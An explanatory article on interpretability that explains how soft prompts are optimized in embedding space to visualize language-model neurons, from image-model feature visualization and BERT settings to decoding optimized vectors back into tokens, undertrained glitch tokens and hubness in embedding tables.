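# Optimizing soft prompts in embedding space to visualize language-model neurons

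## What does it mean to optimize a soft prompt for a neuron?

Soft-prompt optimization is a technique from interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks. A researcher picks one neuron in a language model and feeds the model a short sequence of adjustable vectors in place of word vectors. The researcher then uses a computer to adjust those vectors in small steps until the neuron's output stops rising, and looks up the words nearest to the result, hoping they show what the neuron responds to. The technique comes from image models, where it has produced recognizable pictures of fur, balls and animal faces. It has mostly failed on text because the vectors tend to end up far from every word.

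### Tokens, layers and two kinds of neuron

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list called the vocabulary. BERT, which Google published in 2018 and much of this research uses, has a vocabulary of 30,522 tokens. The blog post *Visualizing BERT's context-free embeddings* gives the example "That bear was overbearing!", which BERT splits into "That", "bear", "was", "over", "##bearing" and "!". The hash signs mark a piece that continues a word.

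The model has a table with one learned vector, the token embedding, for each token. BERT's table has 30,522 vectors of 768 numbers each, so each vector is a point in a 768-dimensional space, called the embedding space. Nearly all points in this space correspond to no token. Soft prompts are possible because the first layer multiplies and adds whatever numbers it receives, whether or not they come from the table.

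What happens next is easiest to describe as a running sum. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, write it, for each position in the text, as

r⁽ⁱ⁾ = r⁽ⁱ⁻¹⁾ + a⁽ⁱ⁾ + m⁽ⁱ⁾, with r⁽⁰⁾ = e,

where e is the input embedding, a⁽ⁱ⁾ is what layer i's attention block adds (information from other positions) and m⁽ⁱ⁾ is what its feed-forward block adds. The running sum r is known as the residual stream. The feed-forward block, also called an MLP, has an inside of its own. It computes a list of hidden units h, passes each through a nonlinear function, and multiplies the list by a matrix W to get its output, m = Wh.

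Researchers have used "neuron" for two different numbers here. One is a hidden unit, a single entry of h, which adds its activation times one fixed vector to the residual stream (Shone and Dunlap, 2026, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*). The other is a coordinate of a layer's output, a single entry of m or r. The k-th entry of m is the sum of Wₖⱼhⱼ over all j, so an output coordinate combines contributions from every hidden unit in the block.

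The studies use "neuron" in different senses. *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization* (Baeumel, Vijayakumar and colleagues, 2023) uses it for output coordinates, of which BERT has 768 in each of its 12 layers, or 9,216 in all. *Fluent dreaming for language models* (Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar, 2024) applies its search to hidden units of Pythia-12B, a model with 12 billion parameters. *Interpretable Textual Neuron Representations for NLP* (Poerner, Roth and Schütze, 2018) uses Imaginet, a small, older recurrent model without the blocks described above. The single neurons it examines are coordinates of Imaginet's output layer, and in the half of the model that predicts text, each coordinate is the score of one possible next word.

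The distinction matters because the two kinds of neuron seem to behave differently. Arora and colleagues looked for the smallest set of units that could account for how Llama 3.1 8B makes verbs agree with their subjects, and the sets of hidden units were about 100 times smaller than the sets of output coordinates. They hypothesize that this is because the nonlinear function acts on each hidden unit separately, which encourages the model's computation to line up with the hidden units but not with the output coordinates. So if a search for one BERT output coordinate produces nonsense, the choice of axis may be part of the reason.

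For some years, many researchers gave up on single neurons of either kind because one neuron often fires on several unrelated inputs. They turned to features, which are directions in a model's activations that represent some property of the input, whether or not they line up with a neuron. The usual tool for finding features is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rebuilds the model's activations from a few active units called latents. *ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for methods that rewrite prompts, describes latents as more precise targets for feature visualization than neurons. Later work has been more favorable to hidden units. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, found them sparse, predictable and possible to describe concisely. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability,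 Part 1*, found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Visualizing a single neuron is therefore more reasonable than it seemed in 2023, at least when the neuron is a hidden unit.

### Feature visualization in image models

The basic method dates from 2009. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, proposed to hold a trained network's weights fixed and adjust the image instead. They called this activation maximization, and wrote the goal as

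x* = arg max h(x), subject to ‖x‖ = ρ,

where x is the image as a list of pixel values, h(x) is the activation of the chosen unit, and ρ fixes the overall size of x. The search starts from random pixels. At each step the computer works out the gradient, which gives for every pixel how much the activation would rise if that pixel's value rose slightly, and moves all the pixels a short way in that direction. It then rescales the image to the average size of the images in the dataset. The loop ends when the activation barely grows any more. The rescaling matters: a first-layer unit responds in proportion to its input, bias aside, so without a limit the search could raise the activation forever just by turning up the contrast.

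This worked surprisingly well on tiny images. Erhan and colleagues used 28×28-pixel handwritten digits and 12×12-pixel patches of natural photographs, and tried nine random starting points for each unit. Most starts led to roughly the same pattern. Some units in the third layer gave shapes like digits, and others gave corners. With 20×20-pixel patches, the search no longer settled on a single best image, and they suspected that the method had worked earlier because the data were so simple.

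Larger networks brought a worse problem. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) ran the procedure on GoogLeNet, a network trained to classify photographs. They found that plain gradient ascent produces an image full of noise and meaningless fine-grained patterns to which the neuron responds strongly. If the search runs long enough, the image also shows some of what the neuron really detects, but the noise dominates. They link these images to adversarial examples, inputs that exploit quirks of a network and mean nothing to a person. They think part of the cause is the way GoogLeNet skips and pools pixels, which creates a checkerboard pattern in the gradient.

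The cure is a regularizer, an extra term or constraint that keeps the optimized image close to some kind of ordinary image. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015) had already introduced several because earlier attempts gave less recognizable pictures. Olah and colleagues sort the options into three families:

- Frequency penalties punish differences between neighbouring pixels, or blur the image at every step. They also suppress real edges.
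- Transformation robustness shifts, rotates or rescales the image slightly before each step, so that only patterns which survive the disturbance can grow.
- Learned priors use a second model of what natural images look like. These give the most realistic pictures, but then it may be unclear what came from the network under study and what from the prior.

Regularizers like these made the pictures informative. One neuron seemed at first to detect the tops of dogs' heads but turned out to respond mostly to fur texture, and it also responded to a photograph of a spoon with a similar texture and colour. Another responded to cats, foxes and cars. These results depended heavily on the regularizers, so we should expect less from the method on text. Blurring makes sense for images because pixels have neighbours and natural images are mostly smooth. The 768 numbers of an embedding have no neighbours,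 and nobody can tell by looking which lists of 768 numbers are natural.

### From pixels to soft prompts

Text also has a more basic obstacle, because tokens are discrete. *What does BERT dream of?* (Bäuerle and Wexler, 2020) illustrates this with a pixel that turns from green to red. Its green value can fall and its red value rise in small steps, and every colour along the way is valid. There is no such path from the word "green" to the word "red". A gradient gives the direction of a small change, but a choice among 30,522 tokens can only change by switching from one token to another.

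Embeddings look like a way round this. They are lists of continuous numbers, words with similar meanings tend to lie near each other, and the model's layers are differentiable functions of them. Poerner and colleagues state the resulting problem in the same form as the one for images. Let E = [e₁ … e_T] be a sequence of T embedding vectors and f(E) the neuron's activation when the model receives them. Then look for

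arg max f(E) over all E,

with the model's weights held constant. The catch is already visible in the formula: "all E" includes every point in embedding space, and Bäuerle and Wexler warn that the search can finish nowhere near any token.

A sequence of free vectors like E is now called a soft prompt, a name that comes from a different line of work. Around 2021, several groups wanted to adapt large models to particular tasks without retraining them. Writing a good instruction by hand is unreliable, and searching for one means choosing among discrete tokens. The survey *Scaling Down to Scale Up* (2023) describes soft prompts as a way to convert that discrete search into a continuous one. In *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning* (Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant, 2021), the model T5 first turns a text of n tokens into a matrix X of n embeddings. A second matrix P, with p rows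 of the same width, goes in front of X, and the model processes the combined sequence [P; X] as usual. Training changes only P, to raise the probability of the correct answers in a labelled dataset. For the largest T5, which has 11 billion parameters, a prompt of five vectors contains 20,480 numbers. With the default prompt of 100 vectors, prompt tuning this model did as well on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, as retraining the whole model.

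That result is encouraging in that it shows a frozen model can make good use of vectors that are not the embeddings of any words. But the requirement for a task prompt is much easier to meet than the one for a visualization, because a task prompt only has to work, even if a person can't read it.

Optimizing a soft prompt for a neuron uses a frozen model and free vectors, as prompt tuning does, but the goal is to increase f(E), the activation of one unit. This requires no labelled data, and each neuron needs its own search. The vectors also usually make up the whole input, apart from any fixed markers that the model expects at the start and end of a text, so nothing in the objective ties the input to language. In prompt tuning, the vectors come before a real sentence and have to work well with thousands of different ones, which at least limits what they can usefully do.

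### Why not simply search a corpus?

Corpus search is the standard alternative to optimization. One runs the model over a large body of real text, records the neuron's activation throughout, and reads the passages that activate it most. These passages are already text, so nobody has to translate them. Thompson and colleagues point out that one pass over the corpus serves thousands of neurons, while the compute needed for optimization grows with every neuron added, so their method takes less compute only for a handful of neurons. Olah and colleagues add that a dataset shows the whole range of inputs, from those that excite a neuron weakly to those that excite it strongly, whereas optimization generally gives one extreme example.

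Still, a corpus search can miss inputs that strongly activate a neuron, because it finds only text that someone has written. Thompson and colleagues studied a hidden unit in Pythia-12B that responds to phrases such as "i.e." and "for example". It responds more strongly to "i.e. for example", which hardly anyone writes, and also fires on the misspelling "exmaple", which a search would find only in a very large corpus. Poerner and colleagues raise a related worry about neurons that respond to two things that seldom occur together. For the output unit that scores the word "race", the best five-word sequence in their corpus was "finish line at a horse", with an activation of 9.45. Their optimized sequence, "horsed horseback motocycles enthusiast they", reached 13.32 and included a reference to motorbike racing, which the corpus sequence had missed. They also note that a corpus without ungrammatical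 sentences can make a neuron look sensitive to grammar when it only responds to certain words.

The other complaint is that real passages mix the property a neuron detects with properties that merely occur alongside it. Erhan and colleagues noticed in 2009 that only part of a top-scoring input may be responsible for its score, and that it is often impossible to tell which part by inspection. *ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2026) gives the example of a topic that appears in the corpus mostly in one language, so the top passages cannot show whether the neuron responds to the topic or to the language. Optimizing a prompt, by contrast, does not particularly favor including properties that don't raise the neuron's activation.

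Interpreting a neuron from the sentences that activate it most can be badly misleading, as Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. They took coordinate 221 of BERT's final layer, measured at the marker that opens every input, and listed the sentences that activated it most in each dataset. The top questions from the website Quora asked about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from Wikipedia began with a date and recounted an event, and those from a collection of novels had characters pulling things out of pockets and briefcases. Across four datasets, the 25 neurons they examined showed an average of 2.5 different patterns each. Randomly chosen directions looked just as meaningful as neurons, which suggests that some of the apparent meaning came from the way each dataset clusters in BERT's internal space. They recommend searching several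 datasets, so the finding is stronger evidence against trusting one corpus than it is for using optimization. It also concerns output coordinates, and hidden units might be less prone to the problem.

These arguments support optimizing inputs in general, but the successes behind them came from methods other than free soft prompts. Thompson and colleagues found "exmaple" with a search that tries only real tokens. Poerner and colleagues got their racing words by forcing the search to settle on real words by its end. When they let the vectors move freely and took the nearest words afterwards, the activations were lower than those from plain corpus search.

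## How is the optimization run, step by step?

To maximize the neuron's activation f(E), the search treats the soft prompt E as a table with T rows, one for each vector, and d columns, where d is the length of the model's embeddings. It starts from some E and repeats one update:

E ← E + η∇f(E).

The gradient ∇f(E) is a table of the same shape as E, and the step size, or learning rate, η sets how far to move along it. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019) note in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* that researchers pick η by trial and stop when the activation passes a threshold or after a set number of steps. The search may miss the highest possible activation, because f usually has many peaks and climbing leads only to a nearby one.

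Baeumel and colleagues give a full set of settings for BERT. One iteration goes like this:

1. **Forward pass.** BERT receives three positions: its usual opening marker, one free vector, and its usual closing marker. The layers process them as they would any text.
2. **Reading the target.** The target is one of the 768 numbers that a layer's feed-forward block outputs at the free position, before the layer's final normalization.
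3. **Backward pass.** The chain rule, applied layer by layer from the target down to the input, gives the gradient.
4. **Step.** The free position moves along its gradient. The two markers and all of BERT's weights stay as they were.

The optimization ran for 5,000 steps per neuron, with a learning rate of 100 and no regularizer. The activation reliably levelled off within those steps. For the 924 neurons sampled, that comes to about 4.6 million forward and backward passes.

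### Which number to maximize

The search can maximize either the sum u that goes into a hidden unit's nonlinear function or the value that comes out. If it maximizes the output, the chain rule multiplies the gradient by the function's slope at u, which can stall the search. The simplest example is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Its slope is zero whenever the unit is inactive, so the input gets no gradient and never changes. Linse, Barth and Martinetz (2024), in *Leaky ReLUs That Differ in Forward and Backward Pass Facilitate Activation Maximization*, illustrate this with a toy function that adds up the ReLU of every pixel. An all-white image maximizes the function, but pixels that start out negative keep their initial values.

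BERT and GPT-2 use a smoother function, GELU. As u decreases, GELU dips slightly below zero, reaches its lowest point at about u = −0.75, and then rises back towards zero. A search that starts below that point can therefore raise the output by lowering u further, away from the values at which the unit fires. Maximizing u itself avoids this problem and still maximizes the output, because above about u = −0.75 a larger u always gives a larger output.

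Many newer models have gated hidden units, which have no single u. *Auxiliary Metrics Help Decoding Skill Neurons in the Wild* (2025) gives their activation as (w₁·z) × SiLU(w₂·z), where z is the vector entering the block, w₁ and w₂ are two lists of learned weights, and SiLU is a curve much like GELU. This product can have a large positive or negative value, so maximizing and minimizing the same unit may give quite different inputs.

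Image researchers have also tried changing how the gradient passes through ReLU. Linse and colleagues keep ReLU in the forward pass but give inactive units a small slope in the backward pass. After 500 unregularized steps on ResNet18, an image classifier, this raised the average activation from about 300 to 330. *Source code for visual.redirect_relu*, part of a visualization library, changes the gradient only during the first 16 iterations, and only if the normal gradient through a ReLU layer is zero everywhere. It then lets through the part of the gradient that would push inactive units upward.

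The opposite problem is saturation. The recurrent units in Imaginet end in tanh, which levels off at 1. At u = 3 the output is 0.995 and the slope is about 0.01, so the output can hardly increase further. Poerner and colleagues found single units of this kind too easy to maximize to be a useful test, so they maximized the average of a group instead. Baeumel and colleagues avoid both problems at the target because it is a weighted sum with no nonlinear function after it, though the gradient still has to pass through GELU units on its way back to the input embeddings.

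Researchers disagree about whether to maximize an output unit's raw score for a possible next word or image class, or the probability computed from that score. *Feature Visualization* favours raw scores because the easiest way to raise a probability is often to make the alternatives less likely, though it also suggests that probabilities may just be harder to optimize. Nguyen and colleagues point out that an image that maximizes the raw score for "hartebeest" tends to raise the score for "impala" too, so it may not show what is particular to the hartebeest unit. Poerner and colleagues used raw scores for Imaginet's word predictions.

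The target also has a separate value at each position in the text. With one free vector in BERT, the natural choice is to read the value at that vector's position. In models such as GPT-2 and Llama, information flows only from earlier positions to later ones, so vectors after the reading position get no gradient. Reading at the last position lets every vector contribute, while averaging over positions favours inputs that activate the neuron throughout. *Language Model Features*, a web page that reports experiments on Llama and GPT-2, shows that the choice of position changes the result. With five free vectors and coordinate 2000 of the first block's output as the target, reading all five positions gave "called" at every position, while reading only one gave "called" at that position and unrelated tokens at the others.

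### The free vectors and their limits

Baeumel and colleagues used one free vector for simplicity, and they say it is unclear whether their findings would hold for longer inputs. A single vector is poorly suited to studying a neuron that responds to a phrase, because the vector has only the two markers as context. Adding vectors provides more context but also gives the search more freedom, since five free vectors in BERT contain 3,840 numbers.

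The markers stay fixed during the search. BERT's training text had these markers around it, and its attention blocks can draw on them. If the search could also change the markers, it could raise the activation by distorting them, and the result would be even harder to read as words.

The starting point matters because the objective has many peaks. Linse and colleagues give the example of maximizing L(x) + L(−0.2x) for x between −1 and 1, where L leaves positive numbers unchanged and multiplies negative ones by 0.1. A search that starts above zero reaches 0.98 at x = 1, while one that starts below zero ends at x = −1 with a value of only 0.1. Baeumel and colleagues start from random values. In a search over real tokens, Cardoso and colleagues found that starting from text written by the model beat starting from random tokens in 62% of cases, but that even runs from the same start often ended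 at different activations. It therefore seems sensible to run several starts per neuron and keep all the results, since two different peaks may show two things that the neuron responds to.

Whether the vectors need a length limit depends on the target. BERT adds a position vector and a segment vector to each token embedding, then normalizes the sum to a roughly standard length. So a very long free vector outweighs the position and segment vectors but can't raise the activation indefinitely. Extra length also can't raise the activation of hidden units in Llama indefinitely, because Llama's blocks normalize their inputs.

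Llama's residual stream starts from the input embedding e, so when the target is coordinate k of the stream, the search can raise it without limit by raising coordinate k of e, regardless of what the model has learned. *Language Model Features* minimizes the distance between the target and a large constant. This limits the activation to about that constant, but the search can still reach it by raising coordinate k of e. An untrained Llama also gave "called" for coordinate 2000, as one would expect if the search mostly worked this way.

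The learning rate of 100 is hard to compare with the 0.05 used for images in *Feature Visualization* because the optimizers differ. The image work used Adam, which rescales each step according to the size of recent gradients, whereas Baeumel and colleagues used plain gradient ascent. Their search failed to converge with smaller learning rates. They suspect this is because a single neuron has very little impact on the network. BERT's normalization may also contribute, since the gradient that passes back through it shrinks as the free vector gets longer. Linse and colleagues avoid the issue by dividing the gradient by its length, so that every step covers the same distance.

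### Adjusting 30,522 weights instead of 768 numbers

Baeumel and colleagues do not adjust the 768 numbers of the free vector directly. They adjust a list x of 30,522 weights, one for each token in BERT's vocabulary. If M is the table of token embeddings, with one row per token, the free vector is

e = Mᵀx,

a weighted sum of all the token embeddings. A list with a 1 for "dog" and 0 everywhere else gives exactly the embedding of "dog". This may sound like a way to keep the search near real words. But nothing forces the weights to look like that, and as Poerner and colleagues warn, they can become very large or negative. A weight of 40 on "dog" and −25 on "Tuesday" is perfectly legal.

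In fact, the weights can produce any vector at all, provided that the token embeddings span all 768 dimensions, as 30,522 learned vectors almost certainly do. For any vector v, the weights

x = M(MᵀM)⁻¹v

give Mᵀx = MᵀM(MᵀM)⁻¹v = v. There is a lot of slack, too: the weights can change in 29,754 independent directions without changing e at all.

The weights do change the route. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to x is M∇f(e). Its entry for a given token is the dot product of that token's embedding with ∇f(e), or how fast the activation would rise if a little of that token were mixed in. (Cardoso and colleagues use the same numbers to shortlist replacement tokens in their discrete search.) A step adds ηM∇f(e) to the weights, so the vector itself changes by

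Mᵀ(ηM∇f(e)) = ηMᵀM∇f(e).

Direct optimization would have changed it by η∇f(e).

Suppose a vocabulary has three tokens with embeddings (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), and the gradient at e is (1, 0). A direct step moves e by η(1, 0). A step on the weights adds η to the weights of the first and third tokens, which moves e by η(2, 1). This step is longer and tilts towards the direction that the token embeddings have in common. Both steps go uphill, and both versions stop at the same places, because MᵀM∇f(e) is zero only where ∇f(e) is zero. Weighted sums of the three embeddings can still land far from all of them, for example at (500, −300).

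The extra factor, MᵀM, also changes the step size. Averaged over all directions, it multiplies a step by about 40 (30,522/768) times the mean squared length of a token embedding, so a learning rate of 100 on the weights is not equivalent to 100 on the embedding.

Image researchers call this kind of change preconditioning. *Feature Visualization* recommends optimizing images in coordinates that remove the correlations found in natural images. A step in those coordinates multiplies the ordinary pixel gradient by the covariance matrix of natural images, which stretches the step along directions in which such images vary a lot. Multiplying by MᵀM does nearly the same for token embeddings, apart from a constant factor and not subtracting their mean. The BERT procedure therefore already includes something close to the preconditioning that made image visualizations look much better. *Feature Visualization*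 leaves open whether preconditioning only speeds up the search or also steers it towards better peaks. It was not enough for BERT, where the optimized vectors still ended up far from every token.

Baeumel and colleagues also used the weights because they wanted the search to capture word meaning, not information about position or segment. But using the weights does not ensure this, because they can produce any vector, including one that cancels BERT's position vector and imitates a different one. Restricting the search requires constraining the weights themselves. *GPT, But Backwards* (2025), which reconstructs a model's input from its output, starts its vocabulary-sized variables at zero and passes them through a softmax, so the weights are positive and add up to one.

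### Sparse autoencoder latents and other directions

The procedure is almost the same when the target is a feature instead of a neuron. For a feature with direction v in the residual stream, the target is the dot product v·r, where r is the residual-stream vector, and the backward pass starts from v instead of from a single coordinate. The researcher should fix the length of v, since doubling it would double every activation. The shortcut through the residual stream remains, because v·r includes the term v·e, where e is the soft-prompt embedding, and the search can raise this term without limit. Dividing v·r by the length of r removes the reward for making r longer.

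For a sparse autoencoder latent, one more step computes the activation σ(w·r + b), where w and b are the latent's learned weights and bias, and σ sets weak values to zero. Training makes each latent inactive on most inputs, so a random soft prompt will usually start where the latent is inactive and the gradient is zero. Maximizing w·r + b without applying σ avoids the zero gradient.

The token position at which to read the activation also needs thought. Cardoso and colleagues read latents at the last position. Graham and colleagues distinguish latents that fire sharply on one token from latents whose activation spreads over a whole paragraph, such as one that detects French. Averaging over positions makes more sense for the second kind. Averaging also works across neurons. Baeumel and colleagues used their BERT settings unchanged on groups of 10 to 450 neurons, with the group's mean activation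 as the target.

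## How is an optimized vector turned back into tokens, and what can go wrong?

The search ends with a vector v that is not the embedding of any token. Nearest-token decoding replaces v with the token whose embedding is closest to it. Different measures of closeness can pick different tokens for the same v. None of these measures involves running the model, so the chosen token may not activate the neuron at all.

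### The decoding rules

Let eₜ be the embedding of token t, and M, as before, the table of all token embeddings.

| Rule | Choose the token t with |
|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | the largest v·eₜ / (‖v‖‖eₜ‖) |
| Euclidean distance | the smallest ‖v − eₜ‖ |
| Dot product | the largest v·eₜ |
| Pseudoinverse | the largest entry of M(MᵀM)⁻¹v |
| Vocabulary weight | the largest entry of x, where the search adjusted x and v = Mᵀx |

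Cosine similarity, distance and dot product differ only in how they treat a token's length. Cosine similarity ignores it, while the dot product rewards it. For distance, it helps to expand the square:

‖v − eₜ‖² = ‖v‖² − 2v·eₜ + ‖eₜ‖².

The token closest to the optimized vector v in Euclidean distance is the one whose embedding eₜ has the largest v·eₜ − ½‖eₜ‖², since ‖v‖² is the same for every token. This is the dot product minus a penalty for the embedding's length, and the penalty matters less as v gets longer. If all token embeddings had the same length, Euclidean distance, dot product and cosine similarity would always pick the same token. Baeumel and colleagues chose cosine similarity because it always lies between −1 and 1, which makes it easier to interpret than a distance.

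*Language Model Features* uses the pseudoinverse, which treats v as a weighted sum of token embeddings. Of the many sets of weights that produce v, the formula gives the one with the smallest sum of squares, and the rule keeps the token with the largest weight. According to that page, applying the formula to a real token's embedding typically gives one large weight and the rest near zero. That can't be literally true of most tokens in the smallest GPT-2. The weights that the right tokens receive are the 50,257 diagonal entries of M(MᵀM)⁻¹Mᵀ, which is a projection onto 768 dimensions, so they add up to 768. They average about 0.015, so the right token's weight is typically, at best, the largest of many small ones.

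The vocabulary-weight rule is available only if the search adjusted a list of weights x instead of the vector v itself. If the weights start at zero and the search uses plain gradient ascent, this rule gives the same answer as the pseudoinverse, because every step adds a list of the form Mg to x, and only one list of that form produces v. A random start is worse because part of it lies in directions that have no effect on v. The search never changes that part, so the largest weight may be left over from the start. Baeumel and colleagues avoided this problem by decoding the resulting 768-number vector instead of the weights.

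### Checking the decoded token

All of these rules return some token, even when v is nowhere near one. So a decoding needs two checks, both of which use the model:

1. Put the decoded token in v's place and record the neuron's activation.
2. Run every other token in the vocabulary through the model and see whether any of them activates the neuron more.

A token that fails the first check provides no information about what excites the neuron. One that passes only the first check may still be informative, though it isn't the best example.

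The second check takes little compute for a single vector. *Language Model Features* reports running all 50,257 tokens through the smallest GPT-2 in about two seconds on one GPU. At that speed, trying every two-token input would take more than a day, and every three-token input about 160 years. For longer inputs, the only practical comparison is with the best text found by a search over real tokens. Baeumel and colleagues ran the full check for single neurons in BERT and found that the closest word was almost never the most activating one.

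The checks can also reveal a problem in the decoding. For coordinates 0, 1 and 2 of the first block's output in Llama, *Language Model Features* obtained the marker for an unknown word, the marker that opens a text and the marker that closes one. These are entries 0, 1 and 2 in Llama's vocabulary. Running single tokens through the model gave "Hein", "cyl" and "inf" instead. Vectors optimized on an untrained Llama decoded to the same three markers, even though its embedding table was random. The shortcut through the residual stream explains how an untrained model can reach a high activation, but not why a different embedding table would give the same tokens. The decoding seems to have returned the token whose vocabulary number matched the coordinate's number.

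### When decoding is exact

There is one case in which the whole procedure provably works. Suppose the neuron is linear in the embedding, so that f(e) = w·e for some fixed list of numbers w, and the search limits the length of e to ρ. The highest activation is then at

v = ρw/‖w‖,

because w·e is largest when e points the same way as w. The dot product of v with a token is

v·eₜ = (ρ/‖w‖)(w·eₜ) = (ρ/‖w‖)f(eₜ).

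The factor ρ/‖w‖ is the same for all tokens, so ranking them by dot product gives the same order as ranking them by activation. The top token is therefore the most activating one, even if it is far from v.

The other rules can fail here if token embeddings differ in length. For example, let w = (1, 0), and let tokens A and B have embeddings (2, 1) and (1, 0). A activates the neuron at 2 and B at only 1, but cosine similarity selects B because it points exactly along w. Distance selects B if ρ is less than 2 and A if ρ is more than 2, so the result depends on the limit the researcher chose.

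If a model first divides the vector by its length and the neuron is linear in the result, then f(e) = w·e/‖e‖, and cosine similarity, rather than the dot product, gives the exact ranking. For either kind of model, the pseudoinverse is exact only if the token embeddings spread equally in all directions. Otherwise, it gives extra weight to directions in which they vary little.

If the decoding rule suits the model, decoding a single vector can fail only if the neuron is nonlinear or the search stopped too early. The wrong rule can also fail simply because token embeddings differ in length. In practice the neuron is nearly always nonlinear, because even an output coordinate in the first layer comes after attention and a layer of hidden units.

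### A small example of failure

A model with two-dimensional embeddings and four tokens is enough to show how nonlinearity causes trouble. Let the neuron be

f(e) = ReLU(e₂) + 5·ReLU(0.6e₁ − 0.8e₂ − 1.2),

and let the search use vectors of length up to 3. The best vector is v = (1.8, −2.4), with an activation of 9. The table compares v with each token, and its last row adds a fifth token that training has barely touched.

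| Token | Embedding | Activation | Cosine with v | Distance from v | Dot product with v |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | (1, 0) | 0 | 0.60 | 2.53 | 1.8 |
| dog | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.6 | 0.00 | 3.16 | 0.0 |
| red | (0, 1) | 1 | −0.80 | 3.85 | −2.4 |
| the | (−0.6, 0.8) | 0.8 | −1.00 | 4.00 | −3.0 |
| (barely trained) | (0.1, −0.05) | 0 | 0.89 | 2.90 | 0.3 |

With the original four tokens, every rule decodes v to "cat", which doesn't activate the neuron at all. The token that activates the neuron most, "red", is the second farthest from v.

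The cause is the second term of f, which switches on only when 0.6e₁ − 0.8e₂ exceeds 1.2. All four original tokens have length 1, so for them this value is at most 1 and the term stays off. On real tokens the neuron therefore behaves like ReLU(e₂) and activates most on "red". The search found a much higher peak in a region that contains no tokens, and the direction of that peak is unrelated to the neuron's behaviour on tokens.

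Gradient ascent from "dog" moves straight up until it reaches the length limit, then slides along the limit to (0, 3). This is only a local peak, with an activation of 3, but it decodes to "red" under every rule, which is a better answer than the higher peak gives. A higher activation is therefore no evidence that the decoded token is more accurate, which is another reason to keep the result of every start. Limiting the length to 1 would also have worked here, because the second term could then never switch on.

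With the barely trained token included, v decodes to that token instead of "cat" under cosine similarity, because their directions are close and cosine similarity doesn't depend on length. Under dot product and distance, v still decodes to "cat". But under dot product, even the barely trained token's own short embedding decodes to "cat", because its dot product with itself is 0.0125, while its dot product with "cat" is 0.1.

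### Tokens that training barely touched

Real vocabularies contain many such tokens. *Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) explains that developers usually build the vocabulary from one body of text and train the model on another, so some tokens hardly ever occur in training. In a model with separate tables for input and output, the input embedding of a token that never occurs receives no gradient. It stays near its starting value, which is usually small, or shrinks towards zero if training uses weight decay. In a model like GPT-2, which uses one table for both, every training step pushes the embeddings of such tokens away from the model's average output, so they end up pointing in similar directions.

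Land and Bartolo tested suspicious tokens by prompting models to repeat them, and counted a token as confirmed if the model never gave it a probability of at least 1%. They confirmed 200 of 999 suspicious tokens in GPT-J 6B, but only 14 of 993 in Pythia 6.7B. Confirmed tokens typically made up between 0.1% and 1% of the vocabulary.

The best-known example is " SolidGoldMagikarp", with a leading space. Rumbelow and Watkins found it in early 2023 while working on a way to generate prompts, as they describe in *SolidGoldMagikarp II*. They had grouped the tokens of GPT-2 and GPT-J into clusters, most of which made some sense, and looked up the token nearest to each cluster's centre. The same odd strings kept appearing, including " SolidGoldMagikarp", " attRot" and "EStreamFrame". In GPT-J, these were the tokens closest to the centroid, the average of all token embeddings. " SolidGoldMagikarp"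 is 0.063 from the centroid, compared with 1.003 for the average token.

The geometry of the embedding space explains why such a token looks close to everything. *Mapping the semantic void*, a post about GPT-J's embedding space, reports that token embeddings have a length of about 2 and that their centroid is 1.718 from the origin. A typical token is therefore about 1 from the centroid. In 4,096 dimensions, the directions from the centroid to two unrelated tokens are nearly at right angles, so those tokens should be about √2, or 1.41, apart. A token at the centroid is only about 1 from each of them. By the same numbers, its cosine similarity with a typical token is about 0.86, compared with 0.74 for two unrelated tokens. It therefore ranks closer than nearly all unrelated tokens by both distance and cosine similarity, whatever the query token means.

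It is less clear why these tokens are bunched around one point. A tiny starting value plus an offset shared by the whole table would fit better than the usual explanation, which is that the tokens barely moved from their random starting values. Independent random vectors of length 1.7 would point in all directions.

The pattern also varies between models. In the largest GPT-2, Rumbelow and Watkins found that the odd strings were among the tokens farthest from the centroid, while the closest were common ones such as " It", " That" and " There". Someone who decodes vectors from that model might get a run of plausible function words just because those tokens are near the centroid.

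Decoding to a central token is mainly a risk when v is itself near the middle of the cloud, as an average of several tokens would be. If v is far outside the cloud, the dot product and distance rules agree, and both select a token on the outer edge in v's direction, so a token at the centroid can't be chosen. In GPT-J, the tokens farthest from the centroid include "gif", "kids", "cheat" and "journal", along with fragments of characters. By a rough estimate, if v pointed in a random direction, the farthest token would be chosen dozens of times as often as a typical one. So an unconstrained search might well decode to "gif" for several unrelated neurons.

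### Hubness

The general name for this problem is hubness, the tendency of a few points to be among the nearest neighbours of very many others. *Hubs in Space* (Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović, 2010) measures it by counting, for each point, how many other points have it among their k nearest neighbours. The average count is always k, but in high dimensions the counts become very uneven. For 10,000 random points drawn from a normal distribution, the skewness of the counts under Euclidean distance rose from 0.1 in 3 dimensions to 2.1 in 20 and 19.2 in 100.

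This happens because distances between points become more similar as the number of dimensions grows. When all points are almost equally far apart, a point slightly closer than most to the average is also slightly closer to the other points, which is enough to make it the nearest neighbour of many of them.

Nielsen, Macocco and Baroni (2025), in *Prediction Hubs are Context-Informed Frequent Tokens in LLMs*, looked for hubs in five language models. For every token in the vocabulary, they listed the ten nearest tokens. They used the output table but expect similar results for the input table. With no hubness, each token would appear in about ten of these lists. The next table shows the largest number of lists that any one token appeared in.

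| Model | Euclidean distance | Cosine similarity | Dot product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-6.9B | 7,010 | 480 | 6,849 |
| OLMo-7B | 16,758 | 153 | 416 |
| OPT-6.7B | 49,567 | 17,868 | 15,035 |
| Mistral-7B | 15,492 | 5,908 | 19,930 |
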